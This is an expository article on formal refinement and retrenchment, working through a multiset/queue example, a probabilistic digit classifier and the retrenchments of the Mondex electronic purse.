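# Retrenchment and approximate refinement for components that never strictly meet a specification

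## What refinement demands and why learned components fall short

Refinement is a relation between two descriptions of a system that lets one replace the other without any user noticing. It belongs to formal methods, the branch of computer science that describes hardware and software mathematically and proves things about them. One description, the specification, states precisely what a component may do. The other is closer to what engineers build. If the second refines the first, the specification allows everything the built component can do.

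Many useful parts fail that standard. A memory chip fills up, and a neural network sometimes misreads an image. Two weaker kinds of relation are meant to keep some of the rigour for such parts. Retrenchment keeps the shape of a refinement proof but also states where the comparison between the two models applies and how they may disagree. Approximate refinement lets the models differ by a measured amount. An output tolerance ε limits how far apart their outputs may be, or a failure probability δ limits how likely a step is to break the relation between them. Defining the strict relation first makes it easier to see what each of these gives up.

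### A multiset kept as a sequence

*Engineering and theoretical underpinnings of retrenchment* (Banach, Poppleton and colleagues, 2007) starts from a small example. The abstract model, the idealised description, stores a multiset of natural numbers, a collection that ignores order and allows repeats. Its *put* operation adds a number, and its *get* operation removes and outputs one, but the model does not specify which one. The concrete model, the more realistic description, stores a sequence instead. Its *put* appends a number at the end, and its *get* takes the number at the front.

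Since the two models have different states, comparing them requires a retrieve relation G, where G(u, v) holds when the concrete state v represents the abstract state u. Here, G(u, v) holds when the sequence v contains the same numbers as the multiset u, each the same number of times as in u. For example, [3, 7, 3] and [7, 3, 3] both represent {3, 3, 7}.

A developer who wants to accept the sequence as a refinement has to prove two statements, known as proof obligations. One concerns the start: every initial concrete state must stand for some initial abstract state. The empty sequence stands for the empty multiset, which settles it. The other concerns the operations. Let step_C(v, j, v′, p) mean that the concrete operation can go from state v with input j to state v′ with output p, and let step_A mean the same for the abstract operation. For each operation the developer must show:

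G(u, v) ∧ step_C(v, j, v′, p) ⇒ ∃u′ : step_A(u, j, u′, p) ∧ G(u′, v′)

In words: whenever two states stand in the relation and the concrete model takes a step, the abstract model can take a step with the same input and the same output that leaves the states related again. (Banach and colleagues also consider versions in which inputs and outputs may change their form, but a part that has to pass for its specification cannot afford that.)

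For *put*, adding 5 to both sides of a matching pair gives another matching pair. For *get*, suppose the sequence is [3, 7, 3], so the concrete model outputs 3 and moves to [7, 3]. The abstract model can remove any number from {3, 3, 7}, so it can also remove a 3, leaving {3, 7}, which matches [7, 3].

An implementation need not produce every output its specification allows. From {3, 3, 7} the abstract *get* may output 7, but the concrete *get* on the sequence [3, 7, 3] can only output 3. This is not a fault, because the specification left the choice to the implementation. The sequence also outputs numbers in the order they arrived, which the multiset does not guarantee. Banach and colleagues observe that if the customer needed this order all along, the multiset was never the complete specification.

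The obligation requires an abstract match for each concrete step, but not the reverse, so a concrete model that can take no steps at all meets it. Practical versions of refinement prevent this by adding conditions on when an operation must be able to start and finish.

### From one step to a whole run, and into a larger program

Two steps are in simulation when they match as the obligation describes, with related states before and after. A user sees a run of many steps, and a short induction extends the match from single steps to whole runs. Take any concrete run v₀, v₁, v₂ and so on. The obligation on initial states supplies an abstract state u₀ with G(u₀, v₀). Now suppose the abstract run has reached some uₖ with G(uₖ, vₖ). The operation obligation then supplies an abstract step to some uₖ₊₁ with the same input and output as the concrete step, and with G(uₖ₊₁, vₖ₊₁). Since this relation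 is the premise for the next step, the argument repeats indefinitely and covers infinite runs too.

| Operation | Concrete state | Matching abstract state |
|---|---|---|
| start | [ ] | { } |
| put 3 | [3] | {3} |
| put 7 | [3, 7] | {3, 7} |
| put 3 | [3, 7, 3] | {3, 3, 7} |
| get, output 3 | [7, 3] | {3, 7} |

The proof by induction depends on every step restoring G. If one step fails to restore it, the induction cannot continue, and the proof establishes nothing about the rest of the run.

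Refinement steps also chain. Suppose a programmer then stores the sequence in an array. An array state stands for a multiset whenever it stands for some sequence that stands for that multiset. Each array step has a matching sequence step, which has a matching multiset step, so the array refines the multiset directly. *Reading AI Model Compilation in MLIR Through the Lens of Formal Theories* (Absar, 2026) describes compilers for AI models as having this structure. MLIR is a toolkit for building compilers that translate a program in stages. A matrix multiplication becomes a nest of loops, then code for vector hardware, then machine instructions. If every stage is a refinement, the final code refines the original multiplication. Absar adds that in MLIR the proofs needed to show this exist only informally, in the compiler's code and tests.

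*On the notion of correct refinement of programs* (Back, 1980) gives a more general definition, in which a program P′ refines P if P′ satisfies every specification that P satisfies. This makes chaining almost trivial, because if P″ refines P′ in turn, it also satisfies every specification that P satisfies. Refinement also depends on what one counts as correct. A step may preserve partial correctness (the program gives the right result if it stops) but lose total correctness, which also requires that the program stop.

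Replacing one part of a larger program also requires that the constructs combining the parts, such as sequencing, branching and looping, be monotone, meaning that refining a part refines the whole. Back illustrates the method with a program that computes Xʸ by multiplication alone. It sets u = X, v = Y and z = 1, then repeats an instruction that no computer can execute as it stands, "decrease v so that uᵛ · z stays equal to Xʸ", until v reaches 0 and z holds the answer. One implementation subtracts 1 from v and multiplies z by u. A faster one first halves v and squares u for as long as v is even, before doing the same. Either can replace the abstract instruction without re-examining the loop around it, because the loop's correctness depends only on v decreasing and uᵛ · z staying the same.

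For data types such as the multiset, *Data Refinement Refined*, by He, Hoare and Sanders, requires that the concrete type can replace the abstract one "in all circumstances and for all purposes". Checking every program that might use the type is infeasible, but the paper proves that this is unnecessary. If a simulation connects the two sets of operations, then every complete program over the concrete type behaves in a way that the same program over the abstract type allows. Refinement is worth the effort because a finite number of local checks gives a guarantee about programs that nobody has written yet.

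### A digit reader that is right 99.9% of the time

A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data. It typically contains a neural network, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. A training algorithm sets these parameters so that the function fits a collection of examples, and nobody writes down the rule the component ends up following.

Errors are a normal result of building a component by learning. In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report on aircraft systems, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) attribute them to limits inherent in the method, because learning yields a bounded approximation to the required relation between inputs and outputs, and no one can sample all the inputs. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats the data as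 the specification, which will always be incomplete. It describes a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear, and says that perception systems of this sort "will never be perfect".

What one can reasonably ask of such a component is a good record over a stated population of inputs. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, a method for checking neural networks, put the demand as follows. Let f be the network, X a random input from a distribution that the user prescribes, and Y the set of acceptable outputs. The network passes if

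P(f(X) ∈ Y) ≥ η

for a chosen threshold η. This is statistical satisfaction. It differs from the usual aim of verification, which *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) formulates as a property that must hold for every admissible input, so that a single counterexample refutes it.

A handwriting example shows how far apart the two demands are. Suppose the multiset's *put* operation now takes an image of a handwritten digit from a bank's paper deposit slips. The abstract model adds the digit the customer wrote, while the concrete model adds the digit a trained classifier reads. The classifier is right on 99.9% of images from the distribution of that bank's slips. With h(X) for the digit written, P(f(X) = h(X)) = 0.999, and the failure probability δ is 0.001.

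Suppose the classifier reads one image of a 7 as a 1. Both models start empty. The concrete model moves to [1], but the abstract model can only move to {7}, which does not match, so the proof obligation is false. The obligation must hold for every concrete step and contains no probabilities, so a classifier that misreads one image in a billion fails it, as does one that guesses.

Relaxing the specification does not save refinement in practice. If the abstract *put* may add either the right digit or a wrong one, the concrete model refines it, but so does a reader that is wrong every time, because the specification permits an error at every step. The specification could instead keep count of errors and allow at most one in the first thousand images, but the classifier would exceed that limit about 26% of the time, assuming the images are independent draws. Permitting errors only on the exact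 images that the classifier gets wrong would work, but nobody has a list of those images.

Some networks can strictly satisfy a specification. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) describes ACAS Xu, a family of networks for preventing mid-air collisions between unmanned aircraft and other aircraft, as a popular test case for tools that prove worst-case relations between inputs and outputs. The inputs to these networks are a few physical quantities, and the required property can be written down. For a vision system, the National Academies note, it is unclear how to specify that an image contains a car, and the proof methods do not scale to large networks. The digit reader is also hard to specify, because "the digit the customer wrote" is not a formula over pixels.

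### What to ask of a weaker relation

Most learned components therefore need a relation weaker than refinement, and such a relation is easy to define. Three questions distinguish a useful relation from one that only looks like refinement.

A relation that holds between any two systems carries no information about either. In retrenchment, the developer chooses the conditions under which the comparison applies. If those conditions never occur, there is nothing to prove, and Banach and colleagues call the retrenchment trivial. They also construct a default retrenchment, which relates nearly any pair of systems by conceding whatever disagreements arise. They defend retrenchment by comparing it to natural language, where the possibility of babbling does not make purposeful speech less useful. The analogy is fair, but the existence of a retrenchment is still no evidence of quality, which has to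 be judged by reading what the retrenchment concedes.

Refinement survives repeated steps and composition because each step restores the premise of the next, which allows a proof by induction. Once a step may end without restoring G, the prospect of such an induction is, in the words of Banach and colleagues, "gravely wounded". Probabilistic guarantees also weaken over repeated steps. Under independent draws, the digit reader gets a thousand images in a row right with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance of an unbroken run drops below one half after 693 images. Composition is also harder. Engineers often join components through contracts, each of which pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee that the component gives in return. If the program after the reader assumes a correct digit, a guarantee that the digit is probably correct does not satisfy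 the assumption. Largely for this reason, the NSF workshop's participants found probabilistic guarantees hard to integrate into reasoning about larger systems, especially where learned components meet traditional software.

Passing tests cannot prove refinement, because each test examines one input and refinement covers all of them. Statistical satisfaction is a weaker claim and easier to support. Wang and Tsiotras distinguish sampling methods, which run any network on random inputs and report a result with a stated confidence, from analytical methods, which determine with certainty whether the inequality holds but are hard to apply to large networks. Both require the input distribution, which is unknown for a component in use. Agogino and colleagues explain that test data are usually used in its place.

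The substitution can fail badly. Suppose the reader misreads only sevens with a bar through the stem, and these make up 1% of the digits on the bank's slips. It then misreads one in ten of them. In a country where everyone bars their sevens and a tenth of all digits are sevens, the same network's error rate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. Testing on more of the first bank's slips would not reveal this problem, because accuracy on them would still be about 99.9%.

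## A bounded queue in place of an unbounded one

Nobody can list in advance the images on which the digit reader departs from its specification, but the designer of a queue with room for ten numbers knows exactly when it departs from the unlimited multiset. Richard Banach and Michael Poppleton introduced retrenchment in 1998 to allow such departures in formal development. They worked within the B-Method, in which programmers turn a mathematical model into code through a series of proved refinements. The queue comes from the 2007 paper by Banach and colleagues, which examines what happens when the multiset's sequence can hold only ten numbers.

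### Where refinement breaks

The mildest way to impose the limit is to let *put* work only while the sequence holds at most nine numbers. This is still a refinement under the previous section's obligation, because each remaining concrete step has the same abstract match as before. However, a user who tries to store an eleventh number gets no response, not even an error message. Banach and Poppleton (1999), in *Retrenchment*, assume a stricter form of refinement, in which the concrete model must also be able to take a step whenever the abstract model can. The multiset can always accept another number, so the limit alone violates this stricter form.

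Suppose instead that *put* on a full sequence ignores the new number. After eleven insertions the sequence holds ten numbers and the multiset eleven, so the retrieve relation G, which requires equal contents, no longer holds. If we loosened G so that a full sequence could stand for any multiset that includes its ten numbers, G would hold after the eleventh insertion but fail after the next removal. For example, if [1, 2, …, 10] stands for {1, 2, …, 11}, a *get* leaves nine numbers in the sequence and ten in the multiset, but G still requires equal contents when the sequence is not full.

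Removal from an empty queue causes a different problem. An engineer would want *get* to output a message such as EMPTY, but the abstract *get* has no step from the empty multiset. Changing G cannot help, because both models start empty and the obligation on initial states forces G to relate the two empty states.

Since refinement has failed anyway, Banach and colleagues give the queue proper error handling. A *put* on a full sequence outputs FULL and moves to an error state, Overflow. A *get* on an empty sequence outputs EMPTY and moves to another, Underflow. The only operation available from either error state is a new one, *reset*, which outputs OK and returns the queue to the empty sequence, so a user who overflows the queue loses all ten stored numbers as well as the eleventh.

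### The case against weakening the specification

An easy way to restore refinement here is to write the limit into the specification, so that the abstract model also holds at most ten numbers and reports errors. Banach and colleagues admit that such adjustments would work for a queue, but they object to them in large projects, where a specification has other uses besides proofs.

The customer may forbid the change. Certification and validation also rely on the specification document, so altering it can cost more than having the formal specialists work around the problem. The team may discover the mismatch when it no longer has the time or budget to start again. Domain experts also have to read the specification, and an abstract model arranged to suit the proofs may make little sense to them.

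Banach and colleagues also imagine one specification for two platforms, with room for ten numbers on one and twenty on the other. The larger queue violates a specification that requires FULL at the eleventh number, and the smaller queue violates one that requires the first twenty insertions to succeed. Both queues would refine a vaguer specification that permits FULL at any point after the tenth number, but it would guarantee only half of the larger queue's capacity. The developers could also make the capacity a parameter and set it separately for each platform. That seems a good answer for a single limit, but a large system has many. Banach and Poppleton argue that at industrial scale the resulting descriptions become too complex to be of much use, which leaves refinement applicable only close to the code.

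Banach and colleagues also noticed a habit in themselves. Newcomers to refinement often find the choice of what to put in an abstract model unnatural, but they soon learn to pick exactly the details that let the later proofs go through, and then forget that the choice ever felt odd. The abstract model, which was supposed to come first, ends up following from the implementation.

Déharbe, Gomes and Moreira (2009) criticize retrenchment but accept part of this case. In *Refining interfaces*, they wanted to run a counter specified with 32-bit integers on smart cards that lack them. They too reject changing the abstract specification, because the change makes it less reusable and forces the team to verify it again. Their solution stays within refinement by using an adapter that converts each integer into a pair of shorter ones and back. The conversions must be one-to-one and must preserve every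 abstract step exactly, so the adapter suits a change of format but not a queue that runs out of room.

None of this entitles a supplier to deliver a ten-number queue to someone who ordered an unlimited one. Banach and colleagues distinguish preliminary models from the contracted model, which captures all the requirements and serves as the agreement between specifier and implementer. Retrenchment belongs before the contracted model, where customer and supplier can examine the differences. The multiset can stay unchanged as a simple first description of the system, but the customer still has to agree to the ten-number queue.

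### The retrenchment proof obligation

Retrenchment leaves both models alone and weakens the statement that connects them. The obligation on initial states is the same as in refinement. For each operation that the two models share, the developer must show:

G(u, v) ∧ P(i, j, u, v) ∧ step_C(v, j, v′, p) ⇒ ∃u′, o : step_A(u, i, u′, o) ∧ ((G(u′, v′) ∧ O(o, p)) ∨ C(u′, v′, o, p))

The notation is that of the refinement obligation, except that the abstract model now has its own input i and output o, which need not equal the concrete j and p. Each operation has its own P, O and C. (O and C may also refer to the states and inputs before the step, and O to the states after it. The formula omits these for brevity.)

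The within relation P adds a condition to the premise, so the developer has nothing to prove where P is false. The output relation O describes how the outputs compare when a step restores G, and the concedes relation C describes what may hold when it does not. If P requires equal inputs, O requires equal outputs and C is false, the obligation reduces to the refinement obligation.

The earlier, primitive form of retrenchment had no O, and its conclusion was G or C. Developers could still record facts about normal outputs by putting them into C, since an "or" allows both sides to be true. A separate O keeps normal and exceptional behaviour apart, which makes the relations easier to read and to process with tools.

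For the queue, u is a multiset, and v is either a sequence or one of the two error states. G is the original relation, which holds when u and v have equal contents, and it relates no multiset to an error state. The remaining relations follow.

| Relation | *put* | *get* |
|---|---|---|
| P (within) | i = j, and v is not an error state | v is neither an error state nor the empty sequence |
| O (output) | true, since a normal *put* outputs nothing | o = p |
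| C (concedes) | v held ten numbers, v′ is Overflow, p is FULL, and u′ is u with i added | false |

The proof for *put* has two cases. If the sequence holds at most nine numbers, both models add the same number and G holds afterwards. If it holds ten, the concrete model outputs FULL and moves to Overflow while the abstract model adds the number to its multiset, as C describes. For *get*, the concrete model removes the number at the front of a non-empty sequence, and the abstract model can remove the same number, so G and O both hold.

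A full queue allows a concession because the abstract multiset still accepts the eleventh number, which leaves two outcomes to compare. C records how they differ. On an empty queue, the abstract *get* has no step. The obligation requires an abstract step to exist, so even a C that is always true would not satisfy it, and P has to exclude the case. The retrenchment therefore does not describe the EMPTY message or the Underflow state, although users will encounter both. It does not describe *reset* either, because the multiset has no such operation.

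The developer could have excluded the full queue as well. If P for *put* also required at most nine numbers in the queue, the concession C could be false, and the relation would become a refinement that applies under a condition. The proof would be shorter, but readers would learn nothing about overflow. Banach and colleagues keep the concession, and even clauses that the proof does not need, because readers learn more about the design from them. They describe a retrenchment of this sort as "like refinement except round the edges".

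They also considered reversing the obligation, so that every abstract step would need a concrete match. Developers would then have to account for abstract steps irrelevant to the real system, but could ignore some of what the real system does. In the version they chose, the developer has to decide for every concrete step of a shared operation whether P excludes it, it needs C, or it matches normally.

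This design has been described as heuristic, which distinguishes it from refinement. Refinement starts with a definition of when one system can replace another unnoticed, and theorems connect the proof obligation to that definition. Retrenchment is defined by the proof obligation itself. Proving it establishes that the two models stand in the relation the developer wrote down, and any benefit to users has to come from the content of that relation.

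### Relating any two systems

Banach and colleagues count a retrenchment as trivial if P is never true or if C is always true. In the second case, the developer only has to show that an abstract step exists. Both kinds are easy to recognise at a glance.

Their default retrenchment is harder to recognise, because its relations look substantial. It applies to any two systems in which each abstract operation has a concrete counterpart. The developer picks any G, P and O, and a formula supplies a new within relation and a concession:

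P_def = G(u, v) ∧ P ∧ both models can take a step from these states with these inputs

C_def = G(u, v) ∧ P ∧ step_A ∧ step_C ∧ ¬(G(u′, v′) ∧ O)

The proof obligation then holds automatically for any two systems. P_def ensures that an abstract step exists. If this step and the concrete step do not satisfy both G and O, they satisfy C_def by definition.

The formula identifies the overflow when applied to the queue, but it also weakens *get*. The abstract *get* may remove the 7 from {3, 3, 7}, while the concrete *get* removes a 3 from [3, 7, 3]. The outputs differ, so the default concession includes this pair of steps. C is false for *get* in the hand-written version, so the developer has to prove that a matching abstract step always exists. The default version omits this fact, the most useful one about *get*.

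The digit reader from the previous section can have a retrenchment too, with the concession that the stored digit differs from the one the customer wrote. Like the relaxed specification for that reader, this retrenchment admits a classifier that is always wrong, because the obligation does not account for how often a step relies on the concession. Developers can write a numerical bound on the size of a disagreement into G or C, but they don't have to. Banach and colleagues observe that a statement of this logical form cannot express the nearness implied by "almost a refinement".

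They reply that retrenchment was never meant to be used unsupervised. They insist on using it as a "glass box", where customer and supplier can inspect every incompatibility between the models and judge whether it is acceptable in the application. They add that a developer who writes an extreme concession has at least stated how extreme the relation is, and that the proof obligation adds some scrutiny. They are right that the concession discloses the incompatibility, since anyone who reads the one for *put* learns that the queue rejects the eleventh number and what message it gives. The proof adds less scrutiny, because a concession computed from the models' disagreements passes whatever those disagreements are.

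Banach and colleagues add that refinement needs judgement too. A concrete system made of two copies of the abstract one, running in lockstep, is a correct refinement that nobody would want. Poor judgement can do more harm in retrenchment, however, because a careless concession can cover a system that gives a wrong answer every time, whereas the doubled system wastes hardware but still meets the specification.

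Déharbe and colleagues object that this flexibility may be too generous, since it can lead to implementations that do not conform to the original specification. That alone is a weak argument against a notion invented to describe such implementations. Their practical objection is stronger, since in 2009 they found little adoption and no mature tools. Fraser and Banach, in *Mechanized Support for Retrenchment*, had already warned that developers were unlikely to accept retrenchment without mechanical help in proving the obligations. They tried extending the B-Toolkit, a set of tools for the B-Method, but had limited success because its structure and proof assistant were hard to adapt to the new constructs. They then planned a separate tool for comparing models.

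### Runs with gaps

A conceded step may leave G false, which breaks the induction that extends refinement from single steps to whole runs. Banach and colleagues illustrate this with a run of the queue that inserts the numbers 1 to 11 and then resets.

| Operation | Concrete state | Abstract state | Relation that holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| put 1 to put 10 | [1, …, 10] | {1, …, 10} | G |
| put 11 | Overflow | {1, …, 11} | C |
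| reset | [ ] | no matching step | none |
| put 1 | [1] | {1}, if the abstract model starts afresh | G |

After the reset, the empty sequence stands for the empty multiset, and the matching can begin again. But no abstract step leads from {1, …, 11} to the empty multiset. The paper describes the abstract system as if it had "quantum tunnelled" to its initial state. An abstract *reset* would provide the missing step, but the paper omits it to keep the abstract model small.

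In another run, the concrete model has no step to match the abstract one. The abstract model removes the 2 from {1, …, 11}, leaving ten numbers. A sequence of those ten would fit in the queue, and G would relate it to the multiset, but the concrete model cannot move directly to it from Overflow because its only available step leads to the empty sequence. Banach and colleagues call such broken matches punctured simulations.

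A partial guarantee remains, and its extent depends on how carefully the developer wrote C. For *put*, C can hold only if the sequence already held ten numbers. On a shorter sequence C is false, so the obligation requires the step to restore G, and the induction used for refinement still works. Any run that never inserts into a full queue or removes from an empty one therefore has an abstract run that matches it for its entire length. If the developer had written "true" for C, the same two systems would still satisfy the obligation, but it would no longer support this argument, even for the first insertion.

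The condition on the run is an assumption about the program that uses the queue. The queue cannot enforce it, so someone has to establish it separately, for example by showing that the program never has more than ten numbers waiting.

Further restrictions on the two systems can restore full simulation. Banach and colleagues report that this works technically but is of limited use, because such general restrictions ignore systems that behave like refinements nearly everywhere. They expect more from case-by-case arguments, such as an induction on a quantity that decreases until a stretch of matched behaviour ends. They admit that adding an "or" to the obligation was drastic, and wish that logic offered "one tenth of a disjunction" for a gentler departure from refinement.

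### Composition and later variants

Banach, Jeske and Poppleton (2008), in *Composition Mechanisms for Retrenchment*, prove that two successive retrenchments always combine into one, and that in a longer chain the order of grouping does not matter. Suppose a later model of the queue stores only numbers up to 255 and answers larger ones with an error. The combined retrenchment connects the multiset directly to this model, and its concession has three cases: the queue is full, the number is too large, or both. A chain of n retrenchments, each of which may concede or not, has 2ⁿ − 1 cases, or 1,023 for a chain of ten. Many of these may never occur. Developers can shorten the list by strengthening O and C with facts from the premise, but this makes it harder to show that grouping does not matter.

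Performing one operation after another is harder to handle, because the earlier one may satisfy only its concession and leave the later one's premise unmet. The paper's rule therefore uses a strict within relation, which admits a starting point only if every matched pair of steps for the earlier operation ends in states that satisfy G and the later operation's P. For two insertions into the original queue, the queue may hold at most nine numbers at the start, so that only the last insertion can overflow. For k insertions in a row, the limit is 11 − k, so eleven insertions must begin with an empty queue. For twelve, no starting point qualifies, and the combined retrenchment is trivial. The rule is sound, but for the queue it excludes every run that continues after an overflow.

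Several variants restore part of the guarantee lost through the "or". Sharp retrenchment adds a relation V that must hold whether the step establishes G or C, so the conclusion about the states becomes (G ∨ C) ∧ V. For example, V could require *put* to output FULL exactly when the sequence already held ten numbers. In *Sharp Retrenchment, Modulated Refinement and Simulation*, Banach and Poppleton show that special cases regain various simulation properties, and give a natural law of composition for sharp retrenchments.

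Other work separates the well-behaved part of a system from the rest. Poppleton, in *Structuring Retrenchments in B by Decomposition*, splits a coarse retrenchment into finer ones, which can distinguish behaviour that refines the specification from behaviour that approximates it or departs from it. The *put* operation would split at ten numbers, and below that limit its concession would be false. Banach and Derrick (2006), in *Filtering Retrenchments into Refinements*, acknowledge that retrenchment gives "much feebler guarantees" than refinement, and filter the information in a retrenchment to obtain a refinement. *Graded Refinement, Retrenchment, and Simulation* (2023) recasts both notions in a graded framework intended for systems whose behaviour varies between close agreement with the abstract model and large deviation from it.

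Concessions can also be useful outside proofs of conformity, for example in generating fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a system failure back to the combinations of component faults that could cause it. Building these trees by hand is slow and error-prone. *The Mechanical Generation of Fault Trees for Reactive Systems via Retrenchment I* (Bozzano, 2013) describes how to generate them mechanically from a retrenchment between an ideal system and a faulty version of it. The structures of the system and the concessions together determine how the tree branches. The method can also simplify the tree during construction, which may make some otherwise infeasible cases manageable. The multiplying cases of a concession are an advantage here, because a safety engineer wants a list of the ways in which a system can fail.

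## The Mondex electronic purse

Unlike the ten-number queue, the Mondex electronic purse was a commercial product whose design its formal specialists could not freely change. Mondex is a smartcard that holds money and pays it directly to other Mondex cards, without a bank taking part. Platform seven, then part of National Westminster Bank, began developing it in the early 1990s for a chip with an 8-bit processor and 256 bytes of working memory. The main worry was that anyone who broke the security could "print" money. Woodcock, Stepney and colleagues (2008) explain in *The certification of the Mondex electronic purse to ITSEC Level E6* that the bank has little further control once it has loaded money onto the cards.

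Platform seven therefore aimed for E6, the highest level of ITSEC, a European scheme for evaluating secure systems. E6 requires a formal model of the security policy, a formal model of the design, and a proof that the two correspond. The hand-written proof ran to more than 200 pages and exposed a security flaw in a minor protocol, which the developers then corrected. Mondex became the first product to reach E6, in the late 1990s. Proof tools have since improved, and *Retrenching the Purse* (Banach, Jeske and colleagues, 2007) reports that other researchers checked a reduced version of the proof by machine in about a month and found only minor omissions. Researchers have also used the theorem prover KIV to extend the chain of proofs down to program code.

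Banach's group added the retrenchments only after Mondex had been certified, working from the reduced specification that Stepney, Cooper and Woodcock (2000) published as *An Electronic Purse*. Their work therefore shows how retrenchment could have documented a real product's departures from its ideal model, but it does not show that a team under commercial deadlines would have used it.

### Three models and two refinements

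The most abstract model, A, gives each purse a balance and a running total of the money it has lost. A transfer is an indivisible step in which the money reaches the payee, moves from the payer's balance to the payer's lost total, or stays where it is. Two security properties follow easily. "No value created" means that the sum of all balances never increases, and "all value accounted" means that the sum of all balances and lost totals never changes.

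Model C describes the actual design, in which a transfer takes three messages. The receiving purse requests the money, the paying purse deducts it and sends it, and the receiving purse adds it and sends an acknowledgement. Messages may disappear, and a user may pull a card out of the reader at any moment. If a purse abandons a transfer when money could be lost, it logs the details. Its own state does not show whether the money was lost, but the bank can find out by comparing logs, because money is lost exactly when both purses have logged the same transfer.

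The table follows a payment of £20 from a purse holding £100 to one holding £50.

| Latest event | Payer in C | Receiver in C | Payer and receiver in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| request sent | £100 | £50 | £100 and £50 |
| payment sent | £80 | £50 | £80 and £70, or £80 and £50 with £20 lost |
| payment received | £80 | £70 | £80 and £70 |

Model A performs its whole transfer when the payer in C sends the money, and does nothing during C's other steps. The outcome in C is still undecided then, but A has to record either a success or a loss. The refinement obligation used so far chooses each abstract step from the states before it, and a wrong choice here would stop the later steps from matching. Stepney and colleagues therefore used a backward refinement, which starts from the end of a run, when the outcome is known, and works back.

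Backward reasoning also needs explicit restrictions that rule out unreachable states. These restrictions concern the whole system, so a model of independent purses such as C cannot express them. The proof team therefore added a model B between A and C, with C's protocol and these restrictions. A backward refinement connects A to B, and a forward refinement connects B to C. The forward proof uses induction on the length of a run to show that the restrictions hold in C, although they are not part of its definition. Refinements compose, so C refines A and has both security properties, assuming nobody can forge the three messages.

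E6 allows less formal methods below the level of the architectural design, and four differences between the models and the card lie below that level. In *Retrenchment and the Mondex Electronic Purse*, Banach, Poppleton and colleagues call these differences "retrenchment opportunities". They are the limited size of the sequence numbers, the limited size of the log, the use of a hash function, and balance enquiries made during a payment.

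### A large bound and a small one

Sequence numbers distinguish payments that would otherwise look identical. Suppose the request for a £10 payment never arrives, and a later £10 payment between the same purses succeeds but its acknowledgement is lost. The receiver logs the earlier payment and the payer logs the later one. Without sequence numbers, the two entries would look like a single payment lost in transit, although no money is missing.

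Models B and C use unbounded natural numbers for sequence numbers, while the card stores each one in a few bytes. In *Retrenching the Purse*, Banach, Poppleton and colleagues wrote a model D that matches C until the sequence number reaches a limit. The purse then leaves the number unchanged and outputs a message that it is blocked. The concession states that the sequence numbers in the two models may differ and that only the purse in D outputs the error message.

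The original team did not worry about overflow because, in their words, "the purse will physically wear out first". Banach and colleagues replaced this remark with an estimate. The card raises the number by a random amount at each transaction, about 10 on average, so that nobody can exploit the sequence to leak information. A shopper who makes 100 transactions a day therefore uses about 1,000 numbers a day, which would exhaust a 16-bit number in two months. A 32-bit number would last about 4,000 years, even with consumption rounded up to a million a year. They also checked that the randomness of the increments makes no practical difference to this figure.

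The estimate depends on how people use the card. By the same arithmetic, an attacker who ran one transaction every second would reach the 32-bit limit in about 14 years. Banach and colleagues consider such an attack but see little to gain from it, since it would only disable a purse and lock up the money inside.

The log is also unbounded in B and C, but the card has room for only about five entries. Banach, Jeske and colleagues model this limit in D, in their paper on the log, also titled *Retrenching the Purse*. When a purse in D fills its last slot, it enters a new state, displays "Purse blocked. Go to bank." and cannot start another payment until the bank has cleared the log. Under the concession, C's purse has returned to its idle state while D's is blocked, the two messages differ, and C's log contains every entry in D's.

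The two retrenchments look almost the same. In both, the within relation imposes no condition, the output relation requires equal messages, and the concession pairs an ordinary step in C with a blocked purse in D. Both treat the limit as a parameter, so the proofs hold whether it is five or four billion.

However, the argument that justifies the sequence number does not hold for the log, because a few interrupted payments are enough to fill it. Enlarging the log would not solve the problem. One extra bit doubles the range of a sequence number, but each extra log entry needs its own large block of scarce memory. Banach and colleagues therefore had to show that the card behaves correctly when its log is full. A purse in that state cannot record another failure, so a further payment could make money untraceable. Blocking the purse prevents this, and a purse that does nothing cannot break a security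 property that already holds.

With approximate refinement, a developer could define a distance under which a 32-bit range is close enough to an infinite one, and treat the sequence number as a small approximation. Banach and colleagues point out that five is hardly close to infinity in any meaningful sense. They add that someone would still have to justify the chosen distance for the application, so a metric does not remove the need for validation.

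Having many purses in the system creates a further difficulty. If the retrieve relation for the whole system requires every purse in D to match its counterpart in C, one blocked purse makes the relation false, and the retrenchment then guarantees nothing about later steps. A weaker relation requires only that at least one purse still matches, but it does not identify which one. For sequence numbers, Banach and colleagues add a variable to D that lists the purses still matching. This works because a purse's output shows whether it has conceded. A step that ends in the blocked message removes that purse from the list, and the guarantees for the others still hold.

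### The Tower Pattern

A retrenchment from C to D records how a realistic purse differs from the ideal concrete one, but the security properties belong to A. The Tower Pattern connects the two levels by adding a second column of models beside the original.

| Level | Ideal development | Realistic development |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | A | F |
| Between | B | E |
| Concrete | C | D |

Refinements run down each column and retrenchments run across each row. Going from B down to C and then across to D gives the same overall relation as going across to E and then down to D.

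Banach and colleagues built the tower from the bottom. They composed the refinement from B to C with the retrenchment from C to D, which gives a retrenchment from B to D. A general construction then splits this in the other order, into a retrenchment from B to a new model E and a refinement from E to D. Each step of E combines a step of B with any change to D's state that the retrenchment permits. The resulting model contains a lot of duplicated information, which the developers can simplify. For sequence numbers, E is little more than D with B's restrictions added. For the log, E keeps an unbounded log but has D's blocked state and messages.

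For both limits, F can be a copy of A. A always allows a transfer to do nothing, which is what a blocked purse does. The right-hand column is therefore a chain of genuine refinements from the original security model to a purse with limited memory, and that purse inherits both security properties in full.

This recovers the guarantee that was lost with the retrenchment alone, but only because A covers only security. A does not require a purse ever to complete a payment, so a permanently blocked card satisfies it. Banach and colleagues warn that the match at the top is fragile because it depends on D adding so little to C. A more intrusive design might require an F that differs from A.

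### Balance enquiries during a payment

In the £20 example, suppose the receiver asks for the balance after the payer has sent the money but before it arrives. The card displays £50, but in model A the balance is already £70 if the payment is going to succeed. This is quite plausible on a slow connection, because an impatient receiver may check whether the money has come.

The proof team asked for a change to make an enquiry abort any unfinished transfer, which would have made the two models consistent again. The change would have been too costly, since programmers were already implementing the design. It would also have cancelled the payment the recipient was waiting for. The team instead ignored the enquiry's output in the proof and compared the purses' states directly. The resulting specification of the enquiry was so unintuitive that they left it out of the published version.

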